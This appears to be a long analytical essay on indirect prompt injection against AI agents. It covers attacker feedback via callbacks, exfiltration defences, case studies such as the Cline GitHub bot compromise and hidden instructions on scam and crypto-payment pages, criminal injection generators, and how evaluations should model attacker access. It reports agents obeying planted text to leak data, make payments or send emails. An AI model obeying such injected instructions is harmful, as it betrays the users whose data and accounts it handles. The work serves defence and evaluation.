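The attacker in AgentVigil also sets the agent's task and checks the result afterwards, so he knows the agent had a chance to obey. If no message reaches the receiving inbox, he can count the attempt as a failure. Someone who emails a stranger's agent doesn't know whether it had that chance, so a missing message may have several other causes.

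### Why the signal from a stranger's agent is poor

The chance that a planted injection produces a callback is

$$q = e \times c \times r$$

where $e$ is the chance that an agent reads the injection, $c$ is the chance that it complies once it has read it, and $r$ is the chance that the resulting request or message gets out. The attacker observes only $q$. A callback rate of 3% could mean that agents read 30% of the copies, obey 10% of those and always get the message out. It could also mean that they read 60%, obey half of those and run into a filter that stops nine messages in ten. A better wording would help a lot in the first case, while in the second the attacker would gain more from another way out.

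The attacker learns even less from a single missing callback. Suppose agents read 30% of the emails and comply with 6% of those they read, and nothing blocks the resulting request. Before sending an email, the attacker puts the chance that it will go unread at 70%. If he gets no callback, he should raise that to $0.70 / 0.982$, or about 71%, so he has learned almost nothing about whether the agent read the email and little more about whether his wording works.

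He could compare two wordings by sending many copies of each. Suppose agents comply with one wording 2% of the time and with the other 6%. The number of readings he needs for each wording is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[c_1(1-c_1) + c_2(1-c_2)\big]}{(c_2 - c_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the significance level, which limits the chance of declaring a difference between two equally good wordings to 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which gives him an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With $c_1 = 0.02$ and $c_2 = 0.06$, he needs about 370 readings per wording if every request gets out. If agents read only 30% of the copies, he has to plant about 1,240 of each wording to get 370 readings.

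Even this is slightly too few, because the attacker doesn't know which copies the agents read. He has to compare callback rates of 0.6% and 1.8% among all the copies, which takes about 1,290 emails per wording, or 2,580 to compare two drafts. The calculation also assumes that the copies succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely for emails to people at one company.

By testing on his own account, the attacker could make the same comparison with about 370 runs per wording, because he can make sure the agent reads every copy. He would usually need far fewer, since he can also see how each failed draft went wrong. He avoids showing his drafts to thousands of people, any of whom might report them. Callbacks from strangers' agents are therefore a poor substitute for testing on an account. They are more useful for finding out which targets an already tested injection has reached.

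An attacker can learn from callbacks with far fewer readings when agents are easy to fool. If two wordings had compliance rates of 20% and 60%, about 20 readings per wording would be enough to tell them apart, or about 110 planted copies if 30% were read. He needs large samples against strong agents because most of his drafts almost never work on them.

### Limits on outgoing requests

Limits on an agent's outgoing requests lower $r$. They can prevent a theft even after the agent has obeyed the attacker, and they also deprive the attacker of feedback. Lan and colleagues tested several defences in 30 runs each. Every run produced a callback without any defence, and 67% did with a system-prompt rule never to follow instructions from web content. With requests limited to an approved list of domains, the agent tried to send the secret in every run, but nothing got out. An attacker would have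 received no callback, just as if the agent had refused every time, and might have abandoned a wording that the agent had obeyed in every run.

With partial limits, the attacker must send more copies to learn the same amount. If a filter stopped nine requests in ten, the attacker in the example would need about 13,000 copies of each wording instead of 1,290.

A list of approved domains has weaknesses in practice. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at an approved domain and end at the attacker's. Strict lists also cause so many warnings that users may learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address, which ChatGPT may load automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found it on the public web.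 A new address containing a user's passport number would fail this test, and ChatGPT would then either look for another site or show the user a warning. In its later post on agent design, OpenAI adds that the user may see the information that would be sent and has to confirm the transfer, so $r$ then depends partly on how carefully people read the warning.

This check protects the user's data better than it hides the outcome from the attacker. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by security researcher Johann Rehberger, notes that an agent can still leak a little through its choice among pages that the crawler already knows. A choice among 1,000 pages conveys about ten bits, so stealing a document this way would be slow. But the attacker needs only one bit to learn whether an injection worked, and an unusual visit to a page he owns might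 supply it, though other visitors would make the signal less certain. Rehberger suggests storing copies of pages for a few minutes or preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. Either measure would make repeated signals harder to send. He also warns that developers may forget to apply the check in some products.

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live browsing requests leave the company's network (OpenAI, *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). It also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, which shows how much useful work depends on outgoing requests (OpenAI, *Lockdown Mode*). The mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and users can switch it off for a single chat.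 An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answer, but the attacker would find it much harder to learn that it had.

Anthropic made a narrower change to Claude after researchers used its page-reading tool to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetches. A planted page can therefore no longer lead Claude to further addresses, though the page's owner still receives the first request.

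Some callbacks come from software outside the agent. Willison describes a leak in Microsoft Copilot Cowork, which could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. The message went only to the user, but displaying it could load an image from an attacker's server and send data to that server. PromptArmor, a security company, found a similar problem in messaging apps that fetch a preview of every link. If an agent writes a link containing private data in a chat, the app may request the link before the user clicks anything. PromptArmor lists OpenClaw on Telegram as exposed by default. A filter that covers only the agent's browsing tool would miss both routes.

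Actions in connected apps can also have effects that an attacker can see. In company accounts, administrators still control these apps under Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises them not to enable an action that changes something in an app, even a trusted app, unless they can confirm that a malicious actor can't see the effect. An agent allowed to answer strangers' email or comment on public pages can signal to an attacker by doing so, and checking web addresses would not stop it.

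## Which access deployed agents give an attacker

How much an attacker can learn before he attacks depends mostly on how the victim's agent is set up. Anyone can subscribe to ChatGPT and practise on it, but an outsider can't normally practise on an agent that a bank built for its own staff. The table compares six kinds of deployment. The column on the target's output covers what the attacker can see of the victim's own agent rather than a copy. The entries describe the usual case, and individual products differ.

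| Deployment | Test copy | Weights | Harness code | Target's own output | User's task | Documented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription assistants and browser agents | Yes, with an account | No | Mostly hidden | Only through callbacks or side effects | A guess | ChatGPT Deep Research (ShadowLeak) |
| Self-hosted open-source agents | Yes | Only if the owner runs an open model | Yes | Only through callbacks or side effects | A guess | OpenClaw (MemGhost tests) |
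| Products built on open-weight models | Usually | Yes, if he can identify the model | Varies | Only through callbacks or side effects | A guess | HuggingChat (Neural Exec) |
| Agents internal to a company | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, apart from visible decisions | Often clear from the agent's job | Scam page aimed at an advert reviewer |
| Support agents that answer strangers | He can query the target itself | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, in his own conversation | Yes, he writes the request | Cline answering GitHub issues (test) |
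| Coding agents on public repositories | Yes, by copying the repository | Only if the agent uses an open model | Often | Often, in comments | Often, in a public file | Attack on Cline's repository, January 2026 |

### Products that anyone can obtain

A subscription gives an attacker a very good shadow agent. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how Johann Rehberger set out in August 2025 to publish one report a day on security flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month he had covered ChatGPT, Codex, Cursor, Devin, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Jules, among others, and all of them were vulnerable. If one outsider can test that many products in a few weeks, an attacker can test the one he is targeting. But a subscription doesn't give him the weights or the parts of the harness that run on the provider's servers, and it shows him only his own sessions.

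With a self-hosted agent such as OpenClaw, the attacker can also download the harness and read how it arranges email, memory and tool results. The owner chooses the model, which may be a closed one reached over the internet. The attacker can't read the owner's instructions for scheduled mail checks, which such agents typically keep in a file.

An attacker can also get white-box access to a product built on an open-weight model if they know which model it runs, as the researchers who attacked HuggingChat did. The attacker has less access if the company doesn't name its model or has fine-tuned it privately. Having the weights may help mainly by letting attackers test in private, since gradients added little in the experiments on agents.

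### Agents that the attacker can't sign up for

Companies also run agents that outsiders never use directly, such as ones that screen job applications or check adverts. An attacker can't query these agents but may know their task very well, because each agent does the same job all day.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), from the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam page that sold "military glasses" at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advert to approve it. One page contained 24 injection attempts, which used different wordings and ways of hiding the text, and the attacker had labelled the methods in the code. Delivering many versions at once is a reasonable approach for an attacker who can't test which one works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would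 be 38%. The real chance is probably lower, because a reviewer that notices one attempt may reject the whole page. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has worked on a deployed advert checker.

If a company uses a commercial assistant internally, an attacker can buy the same product but still won't have the company's documents, connected apps or administrator settings. The attacker's copy will therefore match the company's model more closely than it matches the setup around the model.

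Support agents are the opposite case, because they are meant to answer strangers. The attacker is the user, so he writes the request, reads the reply and can try again. His message is a direct injection, but it can still harm others if the agent has access to data he shouldn't see. *GitInject* (2026), a study of agents on the code-hosting site GitHub, describes a setup much like a company help desk. The researchers set up Cline, an open-source coding agent, to respond to issues, which are public reports of bugs or questions. In an issue worded as a routine diagnostic request, a stranger asked for a list of the owner's private repositories. Cline put the list in its reply, visible to anyone who could read the issue. If a support system passes the attacker's message to a second agent whose output only staff can see, the attacker is blind again.

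### Coding agents on public repositories

Attackers can often learn the most about coding agents that run on public repositories. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added a bot to their own GitHub repository to run Claude on every new issue. The bot's public configuration file named the exact model, listed its tools, which included a command shell, and contained the prompt. An attacker could therefore read the task in advance instead of guessing it. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue.

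In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan (2026) tested this by running the bot on a copy of the repository with his own API key, changing little except a setting to record more detail. He put an instruction to install a piece of software in an issue title, and Claude followed it in every attempt. An attacker could then have run his own code and eventually reached the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. Although Khan had no connection with Cline, his copy matched the target almost as closely as a laboratory copy would.

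Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and received no answer. Somebody else then attacked the real repository. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the attack from a public archive of GitHub activity. Khan's test copy had been public, and the attacker apparently found the injection there. On 28 January, the attacker copied Cline's repository and opened an issue with a malicious title 12 minutes later. He closed it about five minutes after that, then opened and closed more test issues over the next three days, revising his attack on the live target. He also knew how to use callbacks, since the same account had used a callback address two days earlier.

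The harm was small. Khan published his findings on 9 February, and within half an hour Cline's developers had removed the bot and begun replacing their credentials. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the developers deleted the wrong token and left the stolen one active. On 17 February, someone used the stolen token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw. That version stayed up for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw.

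Many projects besides Cline run such bots. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a program that checked 13,392 automated jobs with AI agents, from 10,792 repositories. The program flagged 519 possible injection flaws, and the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model, or about one for every 27 jobs.

An exposed agent doesn't always follow an attacker's instructions. In *GitInject*'s tests, a Codex agent that reviewed proposed code changes revealed the repository's access token in a comment, but attempts to get a token through the text of an issue failed against two agents, one built on Claude and the other on Gemini. The researchers suggest letting only existing project members use Cline's issue bot. A stranger then couldn't attack the live agent or learn from its responses, but could still practise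 on a copy.

### How a test copy differs from the target

Attackers can rarely find as much public information about a target as they could about Cline's bot. An attacker with a subscription can use the same product as the victim, but the victim's version may behave differently.

An attacker's test can go out of date before the victim's agent reads the injection. He might test an email on Monday and the agent might read it on Friday, after the provider has changed the model or a filter. According to Gavish, Google continuously works on the defences of Gemini in Workspace, so tests on that product can go out of date quickly. The attacker can repeat the test on his own account, but he can't edit an email he has already sent. If he owns a web page, he can replace its text whenever it stops working, so a web page suits an injection that has to last for weeks.

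The copy and the target may also run different models on the same day. Some products route each request to one of several models, for example a fast one for simple questions and a stronger one for difficult work. Suppose an injection succeeds 50% of the time on the fast model and 5% on the strong one. If the attacker's short test requests go to the fast model 80% of the time, he will measure a success rate of 41%. If the victim's longer requests go to the fast model only 20% of the time, the real rate is 14%. The attacker can reduce this error by testing with realistic requests, but he has to guess what the victim's requests look like.

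Whether an attack succeeds can depend heavily on which model the agent uses. Researchers at the security company Zscaler built an agent with a web browser and a cryptocurrency payment tool, and tested it with 26 models on the same malicious website, which they had found online. Four models made the payment: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. An attacker who had practised on only one of those four would have greatly overestimated the attack's success on other models.

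An attacker who subscribes to the same agent gets the provider's system prompt automatically, but not the victim's saved memories or standing instructions, which are harder to reproduce. Even a small addition by the user can stop an attack. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user's request for a report made MemGhost fail almost every time on one target.

Settings can change how much an attack achieves even when the agent behaves the same way. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude for Chrome that Manifold Security reported in July. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start one of Claude's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, because Claude then read the data silently. The same setting matters for injections, which use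 planted text instead of a fake click. An attacker can test his own copy with the mode on and off but still won't know which setting the victim uses.

Filters differ too, especially between private and company accounts. An employer's mail gateway may block an email that reached the attacker's own test mailbox.

### What testing costs

The computing is cheap. If each run of a shadow agent uses 20,000 input tokens and the attacker makes 200 runs, about the point where most of Nasr and colleagues' searches stopped improving, the search uses four million input tokens. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) gives two input prices for GLM, an open-weight model: $1.12 per million tokens from the official service and $0.053 from a reseller that advertised to criminals. The input would therefore cost about $4.50 or 21 cents. The model's output and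 the second model that writes the drafts would cost extra, but neither cost is likely to deter an attacker.

Some criminals don't pay for access. The same article describes research by Bitsight, a security company that followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One seller offered a hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the owner of each key pays for the attacks. The tool scans for ordinary security flaws, but a stolen key would work just as well for testing injections, and would link the tests to somebody else's account. But an API key gives access only to a model, so an attacker who wants to practise on the ChatGPT product, with OpenAI's tools and filters, still needs an account for it.

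The more serious problem for the attacker is that every test on a hosted service passes through the provider's computers, where the provider can see it. A long search leaves a recognisable pattern, such as a hundred similar emails in one mailbox that all try to extract data. The provider can close the account and use the draft attacks to improve its defences before the attacker has sent anything to a victim.

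Harder targets take more queries, which gives the provider more chances to close the attacker's account. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the median successful search took 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON. If each query had a 1% chance of getting the account closed, a figure chosen only for illustration, the account would survive 13 queries about 88% of the time and 110 queries about 33% of the time. But closing an account does little if the attacker can open another within minutes. Providers also have to avoid closing the accounts of developers and security researchers, whose queries can look the same.

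It is unclear how often providers catch people rehearsing injections. Bitsight's findings offer indirect evidence that some criminals want to avoid being watched. Mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums, and people who run these models on rented servers have no provider to check their requests, keep logs or ban them. They also have other reasons to prefer these models. Forum members rank them by how readily they comply with requests, and some remove the safety training altogether. However, an attack practised only on an open model may not transfer to a victim's closed one.

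Testing an attack in public can expose it. A stranger apparently got Khan's attack from his public copy, and Bargury could recover the deleted malicious title from records left by the stranger's test issues.

### Injections found on the open web

Most of the injections that researchers have found online are much cruder than the attacks in the experiments. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion web pages. It first looked for phrases typical of injections, then used Gemini to check whether the text was out of place on its page, and finally had people review the results. The Gemini check was necessary because most of the phrase matches came from articles that explain prompt injection.

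Many of the remaining injections were pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. A small number tried to steal data or delete files, and Google judged those unlikely to work. Google saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute numbers.

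*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic study, confirmed about 15,300 injections among 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or roughly one for every 78,000. The study presents them as part of a wider change in how website owners respond to AI agents. Many owners want to keep agents out or influence what the agents write, so not all of these injections are attacks.

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, published by the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, Sewani describes ten injections found on live websites. One contains complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment, and another is meant to delete what looks like a backup folder. Sewani suggests that the eighth, hidden in a part of the page meant for screen readers, may be a probe, a harmless injection that shows an attacker which AI systems are vulnerable before he tries something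 worse. Probing would be a sensible use of blind planting, but the attacker needs to see the result, and Sewani doesn't identify how it would get back to him.

Sewani also reads the similar wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying from the same blog posts would also produce it. Some of his other examples look more like jokes, including one that asks for a poem about corn and one that adds cows to summaries. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two companies' reports and notes that neither found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

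Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes something closer to an ordinary criminal operation, in which websites impersonate legitimate services. One site offered a fake software library and used hidden keywords to rise in search results. Human visitors saw a request to buy a "developer key", while hidden text gave AI agents step-by-step instructions to pay for it in cryptocurrency. The researchers linked the operator to ten code repositories with similar sites. They suspect he kept the price to a few dollars so that payments would stay within agents' spending limits. His wallet had received some money, but never the amount the site asked for, so there is no sign that an agent had paid.

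### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell software that writes injections. In July 2026, Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reported that sellers on closed forums were advertising generators for malicious emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The email generator hides its instructions in white text on a white background. The calendar tool puts its instructions in the meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before he had accepted it, so an agent that summarises the calendar could read the injection without the user opening anything.

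Proofpoint, an email security company, calls the tools experimental and doubts that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF files as intended. It suspects most criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people still works so well. Underhill (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, a later account of the same findings, adds that Proofpoint had not established that anyone was using these techniques widely.

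Such tools could make the attacker's own access less important. A seller can test templates on the popular assistants and spread the cost over all customers, so even a buyer who has never queried a model benefits from the testing. Proofpoint's examples show no sign that sellers do this yet. They use white text and a blunt order to send files, much like the handwritten attacks that mostly fail against strong models in experiments.

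Other evidence from the forums suggests growing interest more than growing use. Bitsight found that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common standard for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% between February and August 2026. Discussion of AI in general rose by 45% in the same period, so much of the increase may reflect AI's general popularity. Sophos, another security company, has seen more criminals advertise for AI prompt engineers since January 2026, but says only a limited number use generative AI in their tools for deceiving people.

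Some criminals reach agents through the harness instead. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Bitsight saw forum members studying a campaign in which about 7,600 fake GitHub repositories spread malware, more than 800 of them posing as add-ons for AI agents. An attacker who gets a user to install such an add-on doesn't need a working injection, because the attacker's code is already on the user's computer.

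### What the scans miss

Google's archive contains only pages that its crawler could reach. It leaves out private email, shared documents, calendar invitations, anything behind a login and most social media. Email is an obvious place to look for serious attacks, since anyone who knows an address can write to it. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, tested this channel for Forcepoint by sending hidden instructions to an email summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the result is weak evidence about commercial products, but a web scan would not have found the email.

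An archive can also miss text on public pages. The scam page aimed at advert reviewers used a script to assemble some of its injections after loading, so they wouldn't appear as readable text in the stored source code. A website can also show one version of a page to a crawler and another to the targeted agent.

Google and Forcepoint both searched for stock phrases, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. This method finds crude attacks but would tend to miss the subtler injections that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' experiments, so the low sophistication that Google reports partly reflects how it searched. Google acknowledges that its method may miss uncommon wordings.

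Short-lived attacks are also hard to catch. The issue that started the attack on Cline kept its malicious title for about five minutes, so a monthly snapshot of the web would almost certainly have missed it.

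## Which access an evaluation should assume

A company testing its email assistant has to decide what the simulated attacker may know and see, and how often it may try. That decision can matter more than the choice of model. Two reports from November 2026 tested three of the same open-weight models and got almost opposite results. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection planted the same fixed injection in 949 simulated tasks for every model. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), sixteen AI agents searched together for injections that worked, sharing notes and their best drafts. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

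| Target model | One fixed injection | Search with up to 150 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.0 | 95 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0 | 99 |

The tests differ in more than the attacker's access. In Reflection, the attacker wants a harmful action, such as forwarding a security code. In Kurakin and colleagues' 100 scenarios, the attacker wants a harmless but irrelevant action, such as recording somebody's blood pressure when the user asked to book a tutor. A model has less reason to refuse the harmless action, and a scenario also counts as broken once any draft works. Still, it would be a serious mistake to treat either column as a fixed property of the model.

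Researchers disagree about which attacker to simulate, partly because they have different goals. Forecasting next month's incidents requires simulating a different attacker than finding flaws to fix does.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the design

The most cautious approach follows Kerckhoffs's principle and tells the simulated attacker how the defence works. The best argument for it is that designs leak, and companies keep using a defence long after that happens. Cline's bot published its own prompt and list of tools, and Choi's team got closed models to reveal their data formats. A defence that withstands an attacker who knows all this should also withstand attackers who know less. Shi and colleagues built attacks against each defence they tested to avoid relying on obscurity. Knowing how a defence works can make a big difference to an attack, as it did for the attacks on MELON.

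The principle comes from cryptography, where the attacker may know everything about a cipher except the key. Some parts of an agent work like a key, such as the random identifiers that OpenAI's Atlas browser gives to page elements. A fair test would tell the attacker how the browser generates these identifiers but not their values in the victim's session, because revealing the values would remove the defence being tested.

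Critics reply that a test can be too severe to be useful. If every defence fails against the strongest attacker, the result doesn't help an operator choose between them, even though one may stop far more of the attackers the operator will actually face. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that many attacks on machine-learning systems don't justify making the model robust, because they are unlikely or the company has a better remedy outside the model. For an email assistant, such a remedy might be to ask the user before sending anything to a new address. They accept that "lab" threat models help researchers understand what attacks can do, but want benchmarks closer to real use.

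Nobody knows the strongest attack, so giving a simulated attacker generous access tests the worst case only if the attacker uses that access well.

### Why a gradient-only test is not a worst case

A common mistake is to give the attacker the model's weights, run a gradient search such as GCG and call a low success rate white-box robustness. An attacker with the weights can also run the model, so he can use every attack that needs only its outputs. Write $Q$ for the set of attacks that need only queries, $W$ for the set that is possible with the weights, and $s(a)$ for the success rate of attack $a$. Because $W$ contains all of $Q$,

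$$\max_{a \in W} s(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in Q} s(a)$$

The worst case with the weights is therefore at least as bad as the worst case with only queries. But a gradient search is only one attack in $W$, and it may do worse than a query attack. On Qwen3-4B, for example, testing only GCG would have given about half the success rate that TAP achieved without the weights.

The inequality assumes the attacker can run the whole agent. Someone who has the weights but must guess the system prompt and filters may do worse than a customer who can query the real product.

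Shi and colleagues' results for Gemini show that an attack that uses token probabilities can also do worse than one that doesn't. They tried three search methods, of which TAP used only the model's final output. They found that a judge model was bad at ranking TAP's failed attempts, so they scored each one by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into the function call the attacker wanted. Like TAP, Actor-Critic had a language model write the drafts, but it scored them by the probability of that function call. Beam Search used the same probability more crudely. It started from a plain request for the private data, added random tokens to the end and kept those that raised the probability. The researchers left out GCG because Beam Search had been more efficient in early tests.

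The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first against Gemini 2.0 and then against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. In every case the attacker wanted a passport number.

| Attack | Score used | Through email | Through the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Final output | 99.8 → 53.6 | 100 → 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | Probability | 66.2 → 40.8 | 96.8 → 59.6 |
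| Beam Search | Probability | 74.8 → 4.2 | 98.6 → 0 |

Success rates fell by 47 percentage points on average. TAP had less information than Beam Search but still succeeded in almost every calendar case after the training. A developer who had tested only with Beam Search would have concluded that the training had nearly solved the problem. The training had included the email function but not the calendar function, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns.

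Researchers on image classifiers made the same mistake years earlier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes defences that made gradient attacks fail without making the model robust, and reports breaking seven of the nine it examined. Shi and colleagues suspect something similar happened in their own tests. In eight of 24 combinations of attack and defence, injections built against the undefended model worked better than those built against the defended one, perhaps because the defence gave the search a poor signal. A worst-case test should therefore include injections developed on other models, and report the result of the most successful attack the attacker could have run.

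### Assuming the access that real attackers have

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, which is why security teams have given little priority to the attacks that researchers study.

In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues describe searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, and finding no incident that involved gradients. They also studied phishing websites that had confused a security company's detector, about 9,000 of them in July 2022 alone. Most looked different from anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the sites used tricks that have been around for decades.

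The talk also shows how little a real attacker may see. Facebook's spam detection had several layers, and the first ones blocked large-scale attempts such as repeated queries. The final decision combined the layers and came with a delay, so a spammer couldn't tell how any one model had responded. The sender of a malicious email is in much the same position when a mail filter screens messages before they reach the victim's assistant.

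Apruzzese and colleagues want evaluations to count the resources an attacker uses, including human work. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners submitted last. Counting only queries would have left out the time the winners took. The researchers also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, supports them in part. It found that research often assumes attackers have information they can't usually get, but also that every threat model it examined applies to some systems in practice.

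The reply is that this evidence has little bearing on agents. Apruzzese and colleagues collected it in 2022, and they concede that they can't yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients. More importantly, real attackers often have extensive access to an agent. Anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and test hundreds of drafts of an attack, and searches of that length broke most of the defences in Nasr and colleagues' study. Attackers also need less expertise than before, since a language model can now do much of the work that the contest teams did by hand.

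Whether an access assumption is realistic therefore depends on the product. An attacker targeting a subscription assistant would usually have query access and a few hundred attempts. If the target were a company's internal advert checker, the attacker would have no query access but would have a very good idea of the task.

### Using frozen injections to estimate incidents

If an operator only wants to know how many incidents to expect, the natural test uses frozen injections, which the tester fixes in advance and never revises, because a stranger's email reaches the victim's agent in the same way. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) similarly argues that simple changes made blind are the most practical attacks on network intrusion detection systems, because outsiders can't query those systems or compute their gradients.

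The expected number of incidents is

$$I = n \times e \times c$$

where $n$ is the number of injections that attackers send, and $e$ and $c$ are again the chances that an agent reads one and then complies. Suppose attackers send 10,000 injections a month, agents read 6% of them, and a frozen test puts $c$ at 0.5%. The operator should expect three incidents a month. He couldn't use the result of an adaptive search in place of $c$. If a search had broken 34% of scenarios, the formula would give 204 incidents, but that 34% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of many drafts worked, not the chance that a single email works.

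If 949 independent trials produce no successful attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.32% (the usual 95% upper limit, which is three divided by the number of trials). At that rate, an assistant that read a million similar injections would comply with about 3,200 of them.

The main objection is that the forecast holds only while attackers keep sending the same kind of injection. Shi and colleagues found that a fixed set of injections can quickly go out of date. Of 1,799 prompts containing injections developed against Gemini 2.0, 92% succeeded against that model but only 18% succeeded against Gemini 2.5. They say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had stopped at that result, since new searches against it produced the much higher rates for TAP in the table above.

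The MemGhost tests showed that a frozen injection can also be very strong if it is well prepared. A forecast based on crude injections from public websites could therefore fail once a seller of attack tools starts testing templates properly.

### Using access that only developers have

Developers can see things that no outsider can, and they may use that advantage to find attacks instead of measuring risk. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker built for this purpose. It works as follows:

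1. A language model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the Atlas agent as if it had met the injection, and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker model revises the draft and repeats the simulation several times before it submits a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the attacker model on its successes and failures.

OpenAI doesn't show customers the agent's reasoning, and expects its own access to that reasoning to help its attacker stay ahead of outsiders. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the CEO when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. Other attacks unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers hadn't found. OpenAI then trained the agent to resist the attacks and released the update. OpenAI eventually wants to use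 its white-box access too. The post gives no success rates, so it shows that the method finds serious flaws but not how many remain.

Kurakin and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to see the target's reasoning. In the first two columns below, the attacker is the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, with and without access to that reasoning. In the third, a stronger model attacks without seeing the reasoning. Each figure is the percentage of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

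| Target model | Flash attacker, reasoning visible | Flash attacker, reasoning hidden | Gemini 4 Argon attacker, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 91 | 89 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32 | 30 | 69 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39 | 27 | 66 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 8 | 0 | 13 |

Seeing the reasoning helped against every target, but the two-point differences mean little because the paper elsewhere gives 83% instead of 89% for what appears to be the same pairing of models. The eight successes against Gemini 4 Argon are more interesting because the same attacker had none when the reasoning was hidden. But the stronger attacker did better without the reasoning than the weaker one did with it. A developer with private access but a weak attacker model may still miss attacks that an outsider with a better model would find.

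Finding more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran two automated attackers against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, retrained the model on each attacker's successes and then tested it with three unfamiliar attacks. PISmith had produced 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer 4,282. But in the worst case, new attacks hijacked the PISmith-trained model on 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained model on 11. The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups.

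The researchers think an automated attacker tends to reuse one successful trick in thousands of wordings. If so, the number of attacks a developer has found is a poor measure of how many kinds it has covered. The sample is small, though, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them.

### What developers test in practice

Google has the weights of its Gemini models, but Shi and colleagues simulated outside attackers with only black-box or grey-box access. Their other assumptions favored the attacker, who faced no rate limits, monitoring, or any of the guardrails that Google adds around the model.

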